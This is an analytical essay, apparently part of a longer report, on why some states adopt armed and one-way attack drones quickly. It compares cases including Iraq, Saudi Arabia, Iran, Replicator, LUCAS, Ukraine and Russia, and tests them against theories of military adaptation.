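Turkey became the main exporter after the 2022 study's data ended. Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* page counts 26 states with armed MALE drones in May 2022, 34 in March 2023 and 48 in early 2025. Turkey was the first supplier to 23 of those 48. Its customers include Poland, Albania and Kosovo as well as military governments in Mali and Burkina Faso, so the link between autocracy and armed drones may already have weakened.

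These counts leave out one-way attack drones. They show that a state no longer needs an aircraft industry to own a drone like the TB2, but they can't show which states could fight with thousands of FPV drones.

### Why ownership is a poor measure

Iraq received between four and eight Chinese CH-4 drones in 2015 and used them against the Islamic State that December. In January 2017 an Iraqi drone killed nine friendly militia fighters by mistake. By 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with one working CH-4, according to a US military report cited in Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). A dataset that records only whether a state owns armed drones would count Iraq as an owner throughout this period.

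Other owners may not fly their drones at all. Kazakhstan has had two Chinese Wing Loongs since 2017, perhaps for prestige. Satellite images and news reports have placed Chinese and Turkish drones at bases of Haftar's forces in eastern Libya, but Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably operate them. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020), from the Center for the Study of the Drone, counted 95 countries with military drones, of which only 12 were confirmed to operate armed ones, with enormous differences in capability among those 12.

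Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or nearly $16 million per drone. IISS says drones in this category sell for $3.5 million to $5 million each, so the rest of the package probably cost at least twice as much as the drones. This rough comparison backs up Gilli and Gilli's argument about support.

### Jordan and Saudi Arabia

Jordan bought six CH-4Bs in 2016, was unhappy with how they performed, and put them up for sale. It has since reportedly withdrawn them from service. Training and maintenance may have been part of the problem, but the aircraft may have been too. Algeria crashed several CH-4s during tests or training, and IISS reports that dissatisfaction with early Chinese drones led Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to look for other suppliers.

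Saudi Arabia had far more money but still struggled to build drones. State companies, private firms and university centers ran separate projects and sought technology from Belarus, China, Germany, Turkey and the United States. A drone factory planned with China in 2017 seems never to have opened. The Saqr-1, a Saudi medium-altitude, long-endurance drone unveiled that year, had apparently not entered service by 2023. Saudi Arabia then signed a multibillion-dollar contract for Turkish Akıncı drones, planned to do up to 70 percent of the work locally, and sent 300 employees to learn from the manufacturer. After about six years, it dealt with its fragmented industry mainly by relying on one experienced foreign company.

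Iran had less money and much worse access to foreign technology, but its Revolutionary Guards wanted drones. Universities and volunteers built the country's first drones during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, and drones remained a minor program for the next two decades. In the late 2000s, the Guards needed them to find targets for Iran's increasingly accurate missiles. They gave the work to a company that had refurbished helicopters. The company copied an Israeli drone that had crashed in Iran, then in the mid-2010s copied Israel's Harpy and enlarged the copy to make the Shahed-136.

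The Shahed is easy to copy now, but after the Revolutionary Guards took a new interest in drones, Iran needed more than a decade to develop the weapon that Russia bought in 2022.

### The US Navy chooses a tanker

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet from Northrop Grumman, landed autonomously on an American aircraft carrier. In April 2015 it refueled in flight. Supporters in Congress wanted its successor to be a stealthy drone that could bomb well-defended targets from long range, while the Navy had been leaning toward a surveillance drone with some light strike capability. In 2016 the Navy chose a tanker instead, the MQ-25 Stingray.

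There were good reasons for this. Navy fighters were using an estimated 20 to 30 percent of their flights to refuel other fighters, which wore out the planes doing the refueling. A drone tanker would free them for combat, extend their range, and be easier to design than a stealth bomber.

The tanker also left the attack mission to pilots. Adoption capacity theory predicts this choice, because a drone bomber would have threatened the job that gives naval aviators their status, while a tanker makes that job easier. Britain's admirals had similarly treated early aircraft carriers as a way to help battleships. But cost and technical caution could have produced the same decision, so the X-47B case is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. The aircraft was also expensive, which makes the case better evidence about resistance to uncrewed combat than about cheap weapons.

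Development of the MQ-25 has also been slow. A prototype first refueled a fighter in June 2021, but the Navy missed its original goal of having the tanker in service by 2024. The Air Force has since become less resistant to armed drones, though its collaborative combat aircraft still support crewed fighters.

### Replicator

The Pentagon's Replicator program tried to get cheap drones to troops faster than normal procurement allows. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 with the goal of fielding thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within two years. They were meant mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defense official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

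Money was probably not the main limit on Replicator. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million to the program from its 2023 budget, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. One of the chosen weapons, the Switchblade 600, costs up to $120,000, so the combined $1 billion would buy more than 8,000. Some of the money went to other things, such as software and larger vehicles, but the Pentagon should still have been able to afford a few thousand small drones.

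The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that technical failures and procurement mistakes had put the program far behind schedule. Several of the selected systems failed repeatedly in tests, according to DroneXL's summary of the report, *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025). The Pentagon moved the program to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the small office for which it later requested $54.6 billion.

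People who worked on Replicator judge it more kindly. T. S. Allen, who directed its first phase until a few months before the deadline, called it "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). He said his team had delivered hundreds of drones, and officials quoted by MeriTalk said thousands more were on contract. Allen was defending his own work, but the two accounts agree on the numbers and differ on whether a signed contract counts as success. The Washington Times (2025) reports another defense, that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology.

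Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had predicted the delay in October 2023, when he told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a schedule only in very limited cases, and only outside the normal budget rules. Some companies that wanted to take part called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing".

The services were another obstacle. A service normally decides what it needs and then buys it, but Replicator's managers in the defense secretary's office chose the drones first and left the services to work out how to use them. In *Exquisite and Insufficient*, Marine major Aaron Barlow compares this approach to the film *Field of Dreams*, in which a farmer builds a baseball field and waits for the players to come.

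Barlow thinks a long-range attack drone force for the Marines would need a unit commanded by a lieutenant colonel. The Marines would have to cut other units to create it, soon after a painful reorganization in which they gave up their tanks. They would also have to stop officers from adding so many features that the drone became too expensive to buy in large numbers. Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?* reports that doctrine, integration and training were still unresolved when Replicator's two years ended.

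### How LUCAS reached combat in eighteen months

The LUCAS program moved much faster. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, first built its copy of the Shahed as a target for American troops to practice shooting down. Officials then realized the target would make a useful weapon, according to Sandboxx's *The LUCAS drone is a needed addition to America's arsenal*.

According to QOSHE, the LUCAS drone went from concept to operational readiness in roughly 18 months, compared with an average of six years for American weapons. Sandboxx gives about 12 months, perhaps because it counts from the start of work on the armed version. US Central Command announced its first LUCAS squadron on December 3, 2025. A Navy ship launched one of the drones on December 16, and they were in combat by February 28.

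This deployment avoided several obstacles that slowed Replicator. The design had already proved effective in Ukraine, so nobody had to argue about whether it would work. Central Command also had an urgent use for it. The squadron belongs to a joint special operations unit, according to AVweb's *U.S. Deploys One-Way Attack Drones to Middle East*, so no service had to reorganize or give up a mission before the drone could deploy.

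Copying an enemy's weapon also meant admitting the enemy had a better idea. QOSHE finds only a handful of American precedents in 80 years, including a folding bridge the Army copied from the Soviet Union in the early 1970s.

The United States took longer than eighteen months to respond. Russia was using Shaheds in Ukraine by the autumn of 2022, more than three years before the American squadron existed. For at least half that time, the delay came from deciding to have such a weapon rather than from building it. The LUCAS also spread through the military more slowly than it was developed. A single command can use a few hundred drones without changing how the rest of the military fights.

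### New buying rules at the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed some of the rules behind these delays in July 2025. He told the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition, rather than as aircraft they must track individually. He also let colonels and Navy captains approve the purchase and testing of small drones, and set a goal of giving them to every Army squad by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. In November 2025 he announced a wider reform that put officials in charge of groups of related weapons and gave them more freedom to trade money and features between programs.

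The Gauntlet competitions address another problem with Replicator, which had selected drones that later failed in tests. A separate task force took over counter-drone purchases in August 2025 and announced its first purchase in January 2026, about 15 months after the Pentagon had made countering small drones the goal of Replicator's second phase.

These changes mostly concern buying. Kunertova points out that Western armed forces have largely operated without dedicated small-drone units, and that it is hard to buy faster, more cheaply and in larger numbers all at once. A colonel with permission to buy drones still needs people whose main job is to fly them. Those people are more likely to stay if they can be promoted, but a new buying rule does not change who gets promoted.

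### Ukraine: a separate branch and buying by units

Ukraine's regular army faced many of the usual obstacles, including slow central procurement and commanders trained in Soviet methods. Volunteers got around these obstacles by working outside the army. Groups such as Aerorozvidka began building and flying drones for the army after Russia first attacked in 2014, so Ukraine had eight years of experience with drones before the full-scale invasion.

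In 2022 individual Ukrainian brigades formed their own drone teams, often with donated equipment. The government turned these efforts into policy over the next two years. In 2023 it simplified approval for new drones and let makers earn profits of up to 25 percent on state contracts, which gave small companies a reason to expand. In February 2024 President Zelenskyy ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch of the military with its own commander, and it formally began work that June.

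A separate branch gives drone specialists a career path. Robert Brovdi, a grain trader before the war, joined as a volunteer in 2022 and built a drone unit known as Magyar's Birds. In June 2025 he became commander of the branch, a rise that few peacetime militaries would allow a civilian in three years.

Buying decisions also moved closer to the front. In early 2025 the Defense Ministry began giving brigades a combined total of about $60 million a month to buy their own drones. Later that year it opened an online marketplace where units choose equipment and the ministry pays the maker. With these funds, the marketplace and the reward points for verified strikes, a unit that is losing drones to a new jammer can switch to a model that still works.

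Soldiers also talk directly to manufacturers, who send engineers to the front or take complaints by phone. Many units have workshops where technicians change antennas, software or warheads. A change can reach a drone in days or weeks because no central office has to write a new requirement first.

The drawback is that drones from Ukraine's hundreds of makers don't always share parts, radios or training. Units with good fundraisers or high scores get more equipment, while others don't get enough. The separate branch helps by setting common standards and spreading methods, but most drone crews still serve in ordinary brigades.

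### Russia: specialist units and central orders

Russia also relied on volunteers at first, but its commanders were often less willing to accommodate them. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators, call signs Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk. In a video recorded beforehand, they said their commander had broken up their drone team and sent its specialists to the infantry. The video caused an outcry among Russian war bloggers, and Defense Minister Andrei Belousov ordered an investigation.

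By then Belousov, an economist who had taken office that May, was already building a different kind of organization. The Rubicon Center, set up in 2024 after Russia had been fighting for about two and a half years, combines combat units with training and the development of new drones. It gets good equipment and selected crews, tests methods at important parts of the front, and teaches them to other units. Belousov announced plans for a separate drone branch in December 2024, and a senior officer said in November 2025 that it existed, about 21 months after Zelenskyy's order.

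Central control worked much sooner for the Shahed. Russia bought the drones from Iran in 2022, and a factory in Tatarstan was making a Russian version by 2023. One design, one main customer and large state orders suited a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates and needs no skilled pilot. IISS notes that the Houthis, who have less industry, could make only simpler Iranian designs themselves.

Russia's experience also shows why centralized militaries can be slower to adapt at the front. An FPV pilot who needs a new radio frequency can't wait for a ministry to redesign a production run. But once Russia's leaders accepted a method, they could spread it widely, which helped them narrow Ukraine's lead in small drones. Both armies now combine central funding with specialist units, though Ukraine's brigades still have more freedom to choose what they buy.

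### How much trust in software mattered

AI was not the reason for most of these changes. Ukraine created new units because it had many human pilots to train and supply, and Russia's first Shaheds needed little more than satellite navigation. Terminal guidance also requires only limited trust in the software, because a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over.

The American LUCAS was similar. Marines testing it in Arizona still described automated target recognition as a later step, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Marines Test LUCAS Shahed-136-Style One-Way Attack Drones at Yuma*. Iran may be moving faster. IISS cites a report that in 2025 one Iranian-made Shahed, probably tested in combat in Ukraine, carried an Nvidia computer for processing images.

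Trust would matter much more for the force that Barlow wants. In a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, his drones would fly to preselected areas of sea, use onboard AI to recognize ships and attack them without further human decisions. The attack would therefore continue if China cut communications. But commanders would have to accept that the drones might hit the wrong ship, and the drones would have to satisfy Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Cheap manufacturing wouldn't remove these obstacles, and Ukraine's experience with human-chosen targets doesn't show how to remove them.

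### Does war explain fast adoption?

Countries that bought MALE drones in peacetime often waited years for them. Drone Wars UK gives enough dates to compare a few purchases.

| Buyer | Agreement or order | First known delivery or use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | June 2020 | In combat, autumn 2020 | 3 to 5 months |
| Croatia | November 2024 | First delivery, November 2025 | 12 months |
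| Albania | December 2022 | Delivery announced, March 2024 | 15 months |
| Kuwait | June 2023 | First delivery, July 2025 | 25 months |
| Malaysia | May 2023 | First delivery, April 2026 | 35 months |
| Italy | US approval to arm its Reapers, 2015 | Armed Reapers operational, late 2023 | About 8 years |

Azerbaijan was by far the fastest, and it was about to start a war. But Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew its TB2s, because a few months is little time to train crews. The table may therefore show how quickly a patron can supply trained crews rather than how quickly an army can train its own. Budget problems and political opposition delayed Italy, and a war might have overcome both.

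War clearly helped Ukraine and Russia change how they fight. It discredited old methods, made commanders accept people they would once have ignored, and showed within days whether a change worked. It also gave drone makers a steady buyer. Peacetime competitions can imitate some of this, but they lack an enemy who tries new ways to jam the drones every month.

Yet war was not enough to make Iraq change how it fought, though it was fighting the Islamic State when it bought its CH-4s. Saudi Arabia's drone projects stalled even though it had a huge budget and had been fighting the Houthis since 2015. The United States began shooting down Houthi drones in 2023 but did not have its own squadron of such drones until 2025. None of these countries faced as much danger as Ukraine, and Iraq and Saudi Arabia could buy other weapons or call on American help.

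Failure in battle may explain why militaries change how they fight better than danger does. Russia's survival was not at stake in Ukraine, but its army could not advance as planned, and a smaller opponent's drones were destroying its vehicles. The US Navy shot down most of what the Houthis fired, using methods that were expensive but worked well enough that nobody had to replace them. This also explains why budget size has mixed effects, since a rich military can afford either to change or to continue as it is.

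The evidence on military adaptation comes mostly from countries that had time to adapt. If Kyiv had fallen in the first week, nobody would now cite Ukraine as a model of rapid innovation. A small state without Ukraine's territory, allies or eight years of earlier fighting might lose before it could turn its volunteers into a military branch.

### Large states lag, but not always for long

Russia is the best evidence that a large state can catch up once its old methods fail. Russia took roughly two and a half years to build an elite drone organization, and it could withstand the delay because it had soldiers, territory and a working arms industry. In a five-week war, it would have fought with the organization it started with.

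The United States is a harder case. It showed with the LUCAS that it can copy a simple weapon quickly, and the Pentagon made its enormous drone request about a month into the Iran war. But the funding is uncertain, the services have kept most of their existing programs, and the war did not threaten American territory or break an American army. If large states change only after failure, the Iran war may have been too mild a shock to change much beyond purchasing. A war with China could be a much greater shock, although losses at sea would be harder to replace than drones.

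A threat can also lead a large state to choose the wrong response. Central Command sensibly emphasized counter-drone systems in response to Shaheds, but this required less change in how American forces attack.

### Checking the theories

Horowitz's theory explains much of this record. Money did not decide who adopted first, and the most disruptive changes came slowest where existing jobs and budgets were secure. The LUCAS, a cheap weapon, moved quickly because it required little reorganization, as the theory would predict.

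His measure of organizational age predicts adaptation less well. Ukraine had a revolution and a military defeat in 2014, so its armed forces counted as young in 2022, and they adapted fast. But Iraq's regime fell in 2003 and its army collapsed against the Islamic State in 2014. That made its army even younger by this measure when the CH-4s arrived, yet it couldn't keep them flying. Youth may make an army willing to change without giving it mechanics, spare parts or steady funding.

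Gilli and Gilli's theory explains Iraq and Jordan better, since both had aircraft but seemingly lacked much of the support needed to use them. It fits Ukraine's FPV teams less well, because they began without an established industry and built their own support from volunteers, workshops and online shops. It fits the Houthis better, since they depended on Iranian designs and could master only the simpler ones.

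The United States was slower than Ukraine to adopt cheap drones, even though it has the stronger AI industry. But these cases provide little evidence for or against Ding and Dafoe's argument, which concerns whole militaries over decades.

Researchers could avoid the theory's circularity by measuring organizational capacity in the Baltic states and Taiwan now, before a war. For example, they could record whether a battalion there can buy a replacement drone without a ministry's approval.
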